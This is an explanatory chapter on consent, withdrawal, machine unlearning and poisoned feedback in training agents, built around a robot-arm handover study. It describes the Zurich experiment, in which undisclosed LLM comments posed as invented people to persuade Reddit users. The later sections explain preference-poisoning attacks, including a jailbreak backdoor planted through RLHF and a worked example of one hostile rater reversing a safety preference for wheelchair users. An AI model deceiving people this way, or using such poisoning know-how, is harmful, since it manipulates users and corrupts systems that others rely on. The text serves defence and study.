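Training data is often reused, and a team may not know for what purpose when it writes the consent form. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this problem in April 2026 in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. The guidelines are a draft for public consultation, so the final version may differ. The ordinary standard is specific consent, in which participants agree to one known purpose. For cases where later purposes are unclear, the guidelines describe two other ways to ask, broad consent and dynamic consent.

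| Consent | What people agree to | Example from the handover study |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One project with a stated purpose | Training this arm to hand over objects |
| Broad | Future projects within a stated area of research | Later studies of how robots hand objects to people |
| Dynamic | What the team knows now, with a new request for each later project or stage | A new request before old recordings help train a robot that dresses patients |

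Broad consent still needs limits. The EDPB does not accept "scientific research" alone as a purpose, and "training AI" would presumably also be too vague. Before each new project, the team should check that it fits the stated area and what participants would reasonably expect. To make up for the vagueness, the team should publish details of each project and offer participants updates. It should also consider an expiry date for consent or an oversight body, which could include a participant. In one of the EDPB's examples, a group of hospitals collects patients' data for research for five years and then has to ask for their consent again.

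Dynamic consent suits long studies in which researchers and participants stay in touch. It gives participants more control but also more messages to answer, and a team that recruits through an anonymous platform may be unable to reach them. For the handover study, broad consent limited to robot handovers would work for the online participants, while researchers could easily ask the ten laboratory participants for consent again.

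Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, "broad consent" covers only storing and reusing identifiable information or biological samples, so it cannot replace consent to the training sessions. If a participant refuses broad consent, a review board cannot later waive their consent for that storage or reuse.

European teams also have to distinguish consent to take part in a study from consent to data processing. A participant's agreement to work with the robot arm is a matter of research ethics, and it may not be the legal basis for processing their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A team can sometimes rely on public interest or its own legitimate interest instead. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a short summary for researchers, advises them to distinguish the two kinds of consent clearly in their forms. Both requests can usually go on one page.

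### Pressure on workers and students

People who fully understand a study may still feel unable to refuse. Under US rules, review boards should take particular care with people who are vulnerable to undue influence, including those at an economic or educational disadvantage. Many paid raters may be in that group.

According to the EDPB, payment that replaces lost earnings normally leaves consent free, but payment that makes up a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to affect it. A single $5 task will seldom affect consent in this way. But a company that gives the same raters forty hours of work a week should not present their consent as the main protection. Those raters need decent employment terms and a way to turn down unpleasant material without losing shifts. Even on a small task, a rejected submission can damage a worker's rating on the platform and lead to less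 work later.

Employees have the same difficulty with their own managers. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) had members of a related laboratory score the reports of a system that reads instructions from a language model's internal activity. The researchers used the scores to help calibrate an automated judge, then used the judge's verdicts to train the system. They told the annotators how they would use the labels, gave them paid time for the task and did not identify them in the released data. But annotation was part of the annotators' regular duties, the researchers describe no way to refuse it, and they sought no separate ethics approval. This approach may well be defensible on Kaushik and colleagues' narrow reading of the rules, but it would be a poor model for a study that films employees' faces.

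Other recent papers describe better practice. Solomon and colleagues had IRB approval, gave participants a tutorial and a comprehension quiz, and warned them that updates could fail. Pay was a weaker point, at £7 an hour plus a bonus of up to £1. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, also had IRB approval for a study in which safety experts judged prompts, many of them deliberately harmful, in 11 languages. Ajmani and colleagues got written consent before scheduling their interviews about AI and confirmed it aloud at the start. Interviewees could skip questions and remove information afterwards, which is particularly valuable if they realise they have said too much about their employer.

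When participants are students, the simplest precaution is to have someone other than their teacher recruit them. The teacher should not learn who took part until after submitting grades. If taking part earns course credit, students who decline need another way to earn it that takes about the same effort.

### Faces and brain activity

Because implicit signals are hard to withhold, the consent form should include a separate question about them. The team should let people refuse the sensor and stay in the study, and switch it off later without giving a reason. A short demonstration also helps, because someone who sees the software score their own frown as "dissatisfied" will understand more than someone who reads the phrase "facial analysis".

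An electroencephalogram might show something that looks medically abnormal, which button presses seldom do. US rules require a team, where appropriate, to tell participants whether it will disclose clinically relevant results. If a robotics group has nobody qualified to interpret them, as may be the case, it should tell participants beforehand so that they don't take its silence as a sign that they are healthy.

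In Europe, some of this information falls into the GDPR's special categories, which include health data and biometric data used to identify someone. An ordinary video of a face does not automatically qualify, but one from which software infers depression would count, because the EDPB includes both data from which someone could deduce sensitive information and the inferences themselves. A team can process such data with explicit consent, which may be broad or dynamic, or under a national or EU law that permits it. Large-scale processing also requires a formal risk assessment.

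Participants' consent does not override the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's recitals class pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions. Software that infers displeasure from a wince is therefore banned in these settings, but software that infers pain from it may be lawful.

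The Act's research exclusions will usually cover a university laboratory. But if a company installed the finished arm in a warehouse and kept training it from workers' expressions of satisfaction, the ban would apply even if every worker had signed a consent form. The safety exception is much more likely to cover a camera that stops the arm when someone looks frightened.

### When a study misleads people

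In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person controls an agent that participants believe is acting by itself. This lets a team test a design before the software exists, and the recordings can later be used to train the real agent. Participants may tell a supposed machine things they would never tell a stranger. A team can also deceive participants in the opposite way, by presenting an AI system as a human.

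US rules allow some of this. In exempt research like the online half of the handover study, the team must warn people beforehand that it will mislead them or keep them unaware of the study's nature or purpose, and they must agree to that. For research that needs full review, a board can waive consent or change its elements if the study meets five conditions:

- The risk is no more than minimal.
- The team could not practicably do the research without the change.
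- If the team uses identifiable information, it could not practicably use anything less revealing.
- The change will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, participants will get the relevant information afterwards.

The first condition matters most for robots. The board cannot approve this kind of change if it decides that the arm poses more than minimal risk. Even if the arm is slow and padded, the team should never mislead participants about a physical danger or about whether the stop button works.

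After a Wizard of Oz session, the team should debrief participants by explaining who was controlling the agent, what that person could see and hear, and why the team hid this. It should then ask again whether it may keep the data, because participants were misled when they first agreed. The team should not train on a session's data until the participant has answered, since it may be unable to reverse the training later.

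The explanation must also correct any mistaken beliefs participants have formed about the agent. Someone who has worked with a skilled human operator may expect the real arm to notice a hand in its way. One conversation may not be enough, because the effects in Treiman and colleagues' experiments outlasted the training.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, they posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a machine had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to guess the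 reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the members in April. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI-written comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They never published the paper, so the figure has not had the usual scrutiny. They also could not know how many of the accounts that replied were also bots.

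One version of the model had learned from old comments that had won a "delta", the mark members give when someone changes their mind. Members had unknowingly helped train an agent that would later try to persuade people like them. US rules would probably have exempted this step, because they do not require consent for secondary research on publicly available information. The exemption does not cover sending new messages to living people.

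The researchers acknowledged that they had broken the forum's rules, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, because others could secretly use the same methods to influence elections, and that people who knew about the test would not have reacted naturally. They said a person had checked every comment for harmful content before it went up. They also had an ethics review, but the university's commission had called the project exceptionally challenging and given them non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules.

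The moderators objected that members had come to talk to other people and had never volunteered for an experiment. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old threads from the same forum, without posting anything to it. Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the study on moral and legal grounds and announced legal demands. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews.

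The American conditions for waiving consent are useful for assessing the Zurich team's defence, although they did not bind the team. Its best argument is that asking for consent first was impracticable. That is doubtful, since it could have recruited volunteers for a forum where some unidentified commenters were machines. Claiming minimal risk is harder, because the researchers did not know who was reading. A rape survivor who confided in an invented survivor could be badly hurt on learning the truth. Checking each comment for harmful wording could not detect the central problem of the speaker being invented.

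### Terms of service

Everyone on the forum had accepted Reddit's terms of service, but that did not make them willing participants in the experiment. Many companies rely on similar terms when they train a product on its users' behavior. Such terms may give a company contractual permission to use the data, but accepting them rarely amounts to informed consent.

Terms of service fail to meet most of the important requirements for consent. Few people read them, and a user who has a question can't discuss it with anyone before clicking. They usually describe the purpose in a phrase such as "improving our services", from which a customer would not learn that pressing a thumbs-up button may change how a chatbot answers other people. They also often limit the company's liability, sometimes even for negligence, which no US research consent form may do. Ajmani and colleagues cite earlier work that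 found such broad agreements cannot feasibly produce real consent.

People who refuse consent to research usually have to give up the product as well. Under the EDPB's draft, a researcher cannot make a service conditional on consent to research that the service does not need. The researcher has to ask for that consent separately. In the draft's example, fans using a music app tick a clearly marked box before they join a university study.

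The best argument for relying on terms of service is that a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot interview each of them, and people would soon learn to click through constant pop-ups without reading them. European law does not always require consent, because a company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests if these outweigh the effect on users. It must then justify the training on those grounds and give people a way to object, and it should not claim that they agreed.

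A company that wants consent can ask for it the first time someone presses a rating button. It could explain in one sentence that ratings help train the system for everyone, and let the person choose whether to send the rating for training or only as a complaint. If someone ignores the question, the company should not train on their data.

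## Withdrawing consent after the agent has learned

Participants can leave a study at any time, but one who says "I want to withdraw" may want to stop sending signals, to have the team delete the signals it has stored, or to have the team remove the influence of those signals from the agent.

Suppose one of the thirty online participants in the handover study emails the team to withdraw her consent a month after finishing her 200 comparisons. She has no more signals to send, so she must want the team either to delete her choices or to remove their influence on the arm. Deleting her choices from the database takes a few minutes if the team can tell which ones are hers. If the team stores only participant numbers, it should have asked her to keep a note of her number. Removing her influence is much harder, because the arm's movements partly depend on her choices and nobody can tell which part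 of the policy came from her.

When a participant withdraws consent, the team should ask whether she wants to leave the whole study or only part of it. HHS guidance recommends a similar question in clinical trials, where a patient who stops taking a drug may still agree to follow-up scans.

### What US rules require

When a participant withdraws completely, the team must stop interacting with them for the study and stop collecting private information about them from any other source. Under HHS guidance from 2010, which is still online, researchers may keep and analyse the data they already have, even if it identifies the person, as long as the plan their review board approved covers the analysis. They may also delete the data, in consultation with their funder.

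The guidance does not cover training an agent. A team whose approved plan describes the training could reasonably argue that it may keep using the old signals, and the guidance does not require it to remove their influence on the agent.

Participants in clinical trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have even less choice. Data collected before they withdraw must stay in the trial's database, because the FDA considers the study scientifically invalid without it. According to the University of Utah IRB's *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, the consent form is not allowed to offer to remove the data. This could affect a team that tests its robot arm on patients as a medical device.

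Not knowing what a team will do is therefore a bigger problem for participants than what the team is allowed to do. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires consent forms to explain, where appropriate, how to withdraw and the consequences of doing so. Under the 2010 guidance, researchers should also tell participants beforehand whether the team will keep their data if they withdraw.

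### What the GDPR requires

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent to data processing at any time, as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal does not make the research team's earlier use of the data unlawful. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB expects the team to stop the processing that relied on consent, delete or anonymise the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it, and confirm to the participant that it has done so.

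Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased on certain grounds, including withdrawn consent. But a participant who leaves a study has not necessarily withdrawn consent in this sense. If the team processed her data on the basis of public interest or its own legitimate interest, she has to object to the processing instead, for reasons related to her own situation, and the team can sometimes refuse.

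Article 17(3)(d) lets a research team refuse an erasure request if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this exception narrowly and wants teams to assess each request individually. Removing one person's data from a large dataset will seldom meet the test. A team has a better case if it has few participants and each one's data matters a great deal, or if it is partway through following a trend over several years. A team that expects to use the exception should tell participants when it collects their data.

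The participant who emailed the team supplied only a thirtieth of the comparisons, so the team could hardly claim that losing them would ruin the study. It could make that argument more plausibly about one of the ten people in the laboratory, but having to retrain the arm would probably not be enough by itself to support it.

The draft's section on erasure does not mention trained models. Shrishak (2025) argues in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* that erasure has to cover both the stored data and its influence on the model, because models can memorise their training data. The EDPB commissioned Shrishak's report but has not adopted its views. The argument is strong for a model that could reproduce someone's face, but weaker for a policy made up of a few speed and grip settings, from which nobody could identify a participant.

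### Setting a cut-off date

The easiest way to honour a withdrawal is to delay training. The team could store new comparisons for two weeks before using them, and promise to leave out those from anyone who withdraws in that time. The agent would not yet have learned from these comparisons, so it would have nothing to unlearn.

A fixed date works if the team trains the agent in rounds, but not if the agent learns while people are still answering, since the first signals may change it within minutes. A fixed date also doesn't help someone who objects later because the team has found a new use for the arm.

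### Retraining from scratch

After the cut-off, the surest method is to delete the participant's signals and train a new agent on the rest. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition of unlearning. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Unlearning succeeds if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training that never included the deleted data. Comparing two finished models can't prove this, because different data can lead to similar models. Retraining from scratch is convincing because the new model was never trained on the deleted data.

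Withdrawal is more complicated when an agent has learned from the participant. If her early answers changed how the robot arm moved before other people saw it, those people judged movements she had helped to shape, and their answers remain in the data. The handover team can avoid this in the online half of the study by recording all the clips with the hand-tuned policy before training starts, but not in the laboratory, where ten people react to an arm that the online participants have already trained.

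Retraining the agent without one participant's data also requires the team to have kept everyone else's. A team that deletes all its recordings after three years, as it may have promised, can no longer retrain the agent this way.

### Training in separate parts

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) that requires less retraining. The team divides the data into shards, with each item in only one of them, trains a separate model on each shard, and combines the models' outputs. When someone asks for deletion, only the model that used their data needs retraining. The team can also add each shard's data in slices and save the model before each new slice, so that retraining can start from the last saved model trained without the deleted data.

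Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting from scratch on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image set, retraining was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from models that had already learned a related task reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

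That trade-off matters for studies with few participants, where every shard is small. But Shrishak notes that a team can put the data it is most likely to have to delete in one shard. The handover team could do this with data from participants who hesitate over its later uses.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning keeps the trained model and adjusts it until the unwanted data seems to have little effect. A team might briefly train the model to do badly on that data, or estimate how much the data changed the model's parameters and reverse the change. This takes much less computation than retraining, but most recent evidence suggests it often hides what a model has learned without removing it.

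*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three outcomes: the model only stops producing the unwanted output, its knowledge is weakened, or it truly forgets. The survey places most methods that adjust the model's training in the first and weakest group, and describes true forgetting in large language models as an unsolved problem.

Several experiments suggest that unlearning doesn't fully remove information from a model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measured how unlearning had shifted the internal activity of language models, then counteracted that shift while an unlearned model was running. Some of the forgotten information came back, and random changes had a much smaller effect. The researchers tuned the method on the forgotten data itself, so the result is closer to an upper limit on recovery than to what someone without that data could recover.

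*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that language models that had unlearned content tended to recover it after further training on harmless data that did not include it. If an agent keeps learning after someone withdraws, that person's influence might return in the same way, without anyone intending it.

Passing existing tests is weak evidence that an unlearning method works, because a better test may later show that it failed. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), existing attacks failed to restore what image classifiers had been made to forget, but a new attack succeeded against several unlearning methods. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly can often still infer it from related facts.

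*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), however, tested an unlearning method for models that handle both pictures and text, and none of four attacks recovered the knowledge. Without the component that suppresses knowledge, the model still refused to answer but had forgotten less, so refusing and forgetting are different. The results are encouraging, but four failed attacks on one method don't show that the knowledge is gone.

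These experiments used language models and image classifiers, and it is uncertain how well their results apply to a robot arm. Checking whether one person's influence has been removed may be even harder when that person taught the arm a preference. If twenty other people also liked slow handovers, the arm will stay slow however thoroughly the team removes that person's influence.

Unlearning can also create a privacy risk. Someone who has both the old and the new model may be able to reconstruct the deleted data by comparing them, according to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026). Shrishak gives a similar warning about anyone who can query a model before and after a deletion. The team should therefore stop offering the old version once it has a new one.

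### One participant leaves the handover study

Suppose the handover team prepared for withdrawals by using SISA for its reward model. It divided the thirty online participants into ten groups of three and trained one part of the model on each group's 600 comparisons. Because each person's choices stayed together, a withdrawal would affect only one part, whereas almost any withdrawal would have affected all ten if the team had shuffled the 6,000 comparisons before dividing them.

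SISA originally combined its models by majority vote, which suits labels but not scores. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes replacing the vote with a sum for models that output numbers. The handover team takes the average of the ten scores. The parts' scores may have different zero points, but that doesn't change the average gap between scores.

When the participant withdraws, the team deletes her 200 comparisons and retrains the part trained on them from scratch, using its other 400. The remaining nine parts don't change. With a single reward model, the team would have had to retrain on 5,800 comparisons, so it processes about 7% as much data this way.

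Suppose the three people in her group chose slow handovers over fast ones 90%, 90% and 60% of the time, and she was the one at 60%. Together they chose slow handovers 80% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.39. Without her, the figure is 90%, which gives a gap of ln 9, or 2.20. If the other nine parts all have a gap of 1.39, removing her data raises the average gap from 1.39 to 1.47 and the predicted preference for slow handovers from 80% to 81.3%.

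Correcting the reward model doesn't change how the arm moves, because its policy has already finished training on the old scores. The team has to retrain the policy with the new scores, starting from the hand-tuned version or from a checkpoint (a saved copy) that predates her choices.

Adjusting the existing policy would be quicker but less reliable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, explain that a language model can't directly unlearn a comparison, because a comparison ranks two responses and the model produces only one. They remove the comparisons' influence from the reward model, then fine-tune the policy to improve its bad responses while keeping it close to its old behaviour elsewhere. This suits their purpose of correcting mistakes, but after a withdrawal, staying close to the old policy could preserve the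 influence that the participant wants removed.

Splitting the policy into ten parts as well would be dangerous. If one part moves the arm to the left of someone's elbow and another moves it to the right, averaging the two movements could make the arm hit the elbow.

So SISA saves less here than it first appears. Fitting a reward model to a few thousand comparisons usually takes little compute. The policy needs much more practice, and the team must repeat its safety tests before anyone stands next to the retrained arm. A team this small could reasonably use a single reward model and retrain everything.

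It should also check who is withdrawing. Shrishak warns that deletion requests don't come equally from all groups and can make a model worse for minorities. If the few people who like fast handovers all withdraw, the arm will learn only from those who like slow ones.

### Whether a contribution can be taken back

Some people would say that a participant can't reclaim a contribution to a shared result. Nobody can withdraw from an average that has already been published, and the other 29 participants also gave their time to train the arm. Withdrawal could also make the arm less safe, because if everyone it frightened could remove their low ratings, the next version might frighten more people. The FDA's rule on keeping trial data avoids a similar problem, since a drug would look safer than it is if patients with side effects could erase their records.

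The EDPB gives an example in which the need to keep a shared record outweighs a personal request. A software developer who has changed his first name asks a research institute to delete an entry under his old name. The institute may refuse because it is studying the software's history and needs to know who worked on it at the time.

The opposing view is that consent means little if people can't revoke it. Unlike a published average, an agent keeps acting on what it learned. Someone who helped train the arm has a reasonable complaint if the team later adapts it for a purpose she objects to, even though she agreed to the original study. Her complaint is stronger if the arm learned from her face.

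The case for letting a participant withdraw consent is stronger for future use. The team should stop using her signals in new training whenever she asks, and should not move the existing agent to a new purpose unless she agrees or they retrain it. It is harder to justify rebuilding a robot arm that is still doing what she agreed to, especially if the new one would be less safe. The team could delete the film of her face but keep an anonymous record that the arm frightened someone.

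### What the consent form can promise

The team has to choose its method before it writes the form, because each method supports a different promise.

| Method | What the form can promise | What it must also explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | The agent will learn nothing from you if you withdraw by this date | After that date, it may keep what it has learned |
| Full retraining | We will train a new agent without your signals by a stated deadline | Other people may have responded to an agent that you helped train |
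| SISA | We will retrain the part of the reward model that used your signals, and then the policy | Until we finish, the old policy still carries your influence |
| Approximate unlearning | We will try to reduce your influence on the agent | We can't confirm that it has gone, and it might return |
| No removal | We will collect nothing more from you and delete your stored signals | The agent will keep what it learned from you |

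With any of these methods, the consent form should state how long the team will keep the data it needs for retraining and which records it can't delete, such as entries in an audit log designed to show alterations. Before recruiting anyone, the team should test whether it can keep its promise by training the agent on an invented participant's choices and then removing them.

The consent form needs a separate sentence about copies. The handover team's form allows the team to share the trained software with other researchers, and retraining the team's own arm doesn't change their copies. The team can promise to replace those copies only if the recipients agree in advance to delete the old version when asked.

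## What bad signals do to an agent, and training that limits the damage

When a participant withdraws, the team knows whose signals to remove. More often, some answers mislead the agent and the team can't tell which. Screening will catch only some of them, so the team also needs a training method that limits the harm from the rest.

### Five ways an answer can mislead

Suppose participants in the handover study compare safe handovers, in which the arm approaches slowly and lets go easily, with faster, riskier ones. They normally choose the safe one 80% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.39 between the scores. The table shows what the team would observe if one answer in ten came from someone else.

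| One answer in ten comes from someone who... | Observed preference for safe handovers | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| presses the wrong button by mistake (honest error) | 74% | 1.05 |
| answers at random (carelessness) | 77% | 1.21 |
| sincerely prefers the fast handover every time (dissent) | 72% | 0.94 |
| likes safe handovers and picks them even when the other clip looks better (strategic exaggeration) | 82% | 1.52 |
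| always picks the riskier handover to spoil the result (hostility) | 72% | 0.94 |

Careless answers weaken what the agent learns, but they can't reverse it. Even if every participant tossed a coin, the observed preference would only fall to 50%. Hostile answers pull it towards zero and reverse the preference once they exceed 37.5% of the total.

Honest errors are fairly harmless unless everyone makes the same one. For example, most of the online participants might choose a crushing grip because it looks steady on the screen. Recruiting more people would then only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

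Dissent and hostility have identical rows in the table, so a training method affects a sincere minority the same way it affects a hostile one. A sincere minority could be a participant with a weak shoulder who likes fast handovers because she can't hold her arm out for long.

### What experiments have measured

Most of the measurements come from language models. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, then reversed some of the comparisons and retrained the models. The smaller model, with about a billion parameters, scored 92.3 on a safety test before any were reversed. It scored 83.1 after they reversed the 0.5% that they expected to matter most for safety, and 92.8 after they reversed a random 5% instead.

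Random reversals moved the safety score by up to about a point in either direction, so a difference of that size means little, but a drop of nine points is clearly a real effect. At 5%, random reversals also cut the model's score for ordinary chat from 89.4 to 84.1. Choosing the damaging answers required the whole dataset and a trained reward model, which an insider might have but an online participant would not.

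An older experiment used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) tested a reward model with seven billion parameters. When trained without poisoned data, the model picked the better reply 73% of the time. When trained with 212 poisoned conversations, 0.5% of the data, its accuracy on prompts containing the trigger was about 40%, worse than guessing.

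Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of damage. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), poisoned reward models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, so a team that checks only those may find nothing wrong.

The damage can also fall on one group of people. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, trained small language models on example replies, which are demonstrations rather than comparisons. When about 1% of the examples were toxic replies to prompts in African American English, a model's replies to that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in Standard American English hardly changed. The handover team should likewise check how the arm treats left-handed people and people in wheelchairs, because an average over everyone could hide a serious problem for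 either group.

In all these experiments, the researchers could edit the training data directly. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked what an ordinary user could do with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. A few hundred interactions made a lasting change to a language model with seven billion parameters. It stated falsehoods about an invented animal, produced fake financial news and wrote insecure code, while its general test scores barely changed.

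To find an upper limit, Hillel and colleagues also wrote false examples directly into the data. When these made up 200 of the 2,000 examples, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. One user would supply a far smaller share of the feedback on a large commercial service, so these results don't show that a single person could do the same to a popular chatbot.

### Why a small share is sometimes enough

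Some theoretical work appears more reassuring. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many hostile comparisons someone would have to add to an honest dataset to make an agent learn a chosen policy. The number guaranteed to be enough grows with the amount of honest data, and once the dataset is large, doubling it roughly doubles that number.

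*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) takes this to mean that misleading an agent may require a large set of added comparisons. This is uncertain because most of the results are upper limits, which prove that a certain number of hostile comparisons would work but not that a smaller number would fail. The theory includes a lower limit for one training method, but that limit becomes meaningless when there is enough honest data. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the absolute number of bad examples matters more than their share. If so, a bigger dataset would offer little protection.

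Differences in what the hostile person wants to change help reconcile the two sets of results. The theory covers attempts to replace an agent's whole policy. Most of the experiments changed something narrower, and there may have been little honest data about it.

In the handover study, too, reversing a preference in a rare situation takes far fewer hostile answers than reversing it overall. Reversing the preference for safe handovers across all 6,000 comparisons would take more than 2,250 hostile answers. But suppose only 60 comparisons show the arm approaching someone in a wheelchair, and one hostile participant answers 30 of them, or 0.5% of the 6,000, always choosing the riskier approach. If 24 of the other 30 answers favor the safe handover, it is preferred in only 24 of the 60 comparisons, or 40%. The gap becomes -0.41, and the arm learns to prefer the riskier approach to wheelchair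 users.

This calculation treats each behaviour separately. A real reward model also draws on what it learned from other handovers, which could soften the effect or spread it to them. Either way, the team should check each person's share of the data on each behaviour, as well as their share of the whole dataset.

### Random assignment and influence caps

The simplest defence is to stop participants from choosing what they judge. If the team assigns the 60 wheelchair comparisons at random, two to each of the thirty online participants, the hostile participant supplies only two answers. About 46 of the other 58 favour the safe handover, so the observed preference is 77% and the gap is 1.23. Twelve of the thirty participants would have to be hostile to reverse the preference.

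This works only if thirty accounts belong to thirty people, since one person with twelve accounts could do as much damage as twelve people. The team must also control what each person sees. A company that learns from its customers' votes can't control this, because customers write their own prompts and can return to one subject as often as they like.

A team that can't assign tasks at random can cap each person's influence instead. With a cap of two answers per person on each behaviour, it would keep two of the hostile participant's 30 answers and all 30 answers from the other participants. The observed preference would be 24 out of 32, or 75%. The team would lose almost half its data on that behaviour, so its estimate would be less precise.

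The greater harm may be to people with unusual knowledge. The participant who judged 30 wheelchair comparisons might have been a wheelchair user who answered so many because she knew what a bad approach feels like. A cap would discard most of her answers, and random assignment would replace them with guesses by people who have never used a wheelchair. It would be better to recruit several wheelchair users for those 60 comparisons and assign the comparisons at random within that group.

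### Losses that allow for flipped answers

The team can also change the loss, the measure of error that the learner tries to reduce. Let P be the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the answer a participant chose. The ordinary loss for that answer is -ln P. If the team assumes that a share ε of answers say the opposite of what the person prefers, the loss becomes:

loss = -ln[(1 - ε)P + ε(1 - P)]

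Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which is the same as setting ε to 5% in this formula, because half of random answers are right by chance.

The change limits how much one strange answer can distort the learner's scores. Under the ordinary loss, the penalty for an answer grows without limit as P approaches zero. With ε at 10%, the penalty cannot exceed ln 10, about 2.30.

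When 10% of answers are hostile and spread evenly across the data, this loss repairs much of the damage. From an observed preference of 72%, the learner estimates a preference of 77.5% and a gap of 1.24. The estimated gap is below the full 1.39 because the formula corrects for answers flipped in both directions, but the hostile answers all went the same way.

The same loss worsens the result in the wheelchair example without random assignment, where the observed preference for safe handovers is 40%. The learner treats some of the remaining votes for safe handovers as mistakes, which lowers its estimate to 37.5% and widens the gap from -0.41 to -0.51. The method assumes that most answers about each behaviour are honest.

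Allowing for errors also skews the estimate when every answer is honest. With a true preference of 80% and ε still at 10%, the learner estimates 87.5%, and the gap rises to 1.95. It treats some sincere answers as errors, which shrinks the share of choices for the fast handover from a fifth to an eighth. A team that sets ε high to be cautious therefore risks discounting minority views.

Hostile people choose which answers to flip, so some newer methods are designed for the worst case. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a form of training that adjusts the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Before training, the method ranks the comparisons by how much each could disturb the training if someone had reversed it. It then drops the top K comparisons or gives them less weight, without identifying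 who was hostile.

The team has to supply K, an upper limit on the number of reversed answers, which it will rarely know. The researchers prove a limit on how far hostile answers can still move the agent, but only for policies with a simple mathematical form. They have run only preliminary tests on other policies. They also calculate that when all the answers are honest, the method distorts training by an amount at most proportional to K divided by the size of the dataset.

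In the handover study, the comparisons with the greatest potential effect are probably those between very different clips, such as a gentle handover and a violent one. Discarding them could remove the clearest evidence of what a dangerous handover looks like. Shi and colleagues, who selected data differently, found some sign of this problem. Removing the most suspect 4% of comparisons raised their smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, but removing 10% raised it only to 93.4. They think the heavier filtering removed rare borderline cases that the model needed, though the difference is small and could be partly chance.

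### Medians and exaggeration

People have more room to exaggerate when they give numbers than when they choose between two clips. Suppose the team asks five laboratory participants how fast the arm should approach, and their sincere answers are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 60 centimetres per second. The average is 34 and the median, the middle answer, is 30. If the person who wants 60 says 100 instead, the average rises to 42, but the median stays at 30. She could change the median only by naming a speed below 30, which would move it further from the speed she wants. If the team uses the median and everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal, nobody gains by exaggerating.

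The team could apply the same idea to the ten-part reward model it built to handle withdrawals. Suppose nine parts have a gap of 1.39, and the tenth was trained on the choices of two honest participants and a hostile one who always chose the riskier handover. The tenth part's training data would favor safe handovers only 53% of the time, giving a gap of 0.13. The average of the ten gaps is 1.26, but the median is still 1.39. The team must take the median of the gaps, not the raw scores, because each part may have a different zero point.

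A median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If two of the five participants feel unsafe at anything above 10 centimetres per second and the other three want 30, the median is 30, the same as it would be without the first two. If the six people who like fast handovers are all in two of the ten groups, a median across the groups may not reflect their preference either. The team should set safety limits separately, not by a median. It should choose the arm's maximum speed with the most easily frightened participant in mind and use people's preferences only below that speed.

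### Guarantees for agents that learn continuously

Some agents learn while people are still answering, so the team can't clean the data first. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, an undated draft by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, presents a training method with a mathematical guarantee for this case. The agent asks for many comparisons between each behaviour and a fixed reference. The method assumes that a hostile person can corrupt at most C of the answers about any one behaviour and that the team knows C. It raises the estimate of how often each behaviour wins, with the largest increases for behaviours that did badly, so the agent keeps trying behaviours that hostile answers may have made look worse than they are. With enough comparisons, the agent will very probably learn a policy close to the best one.

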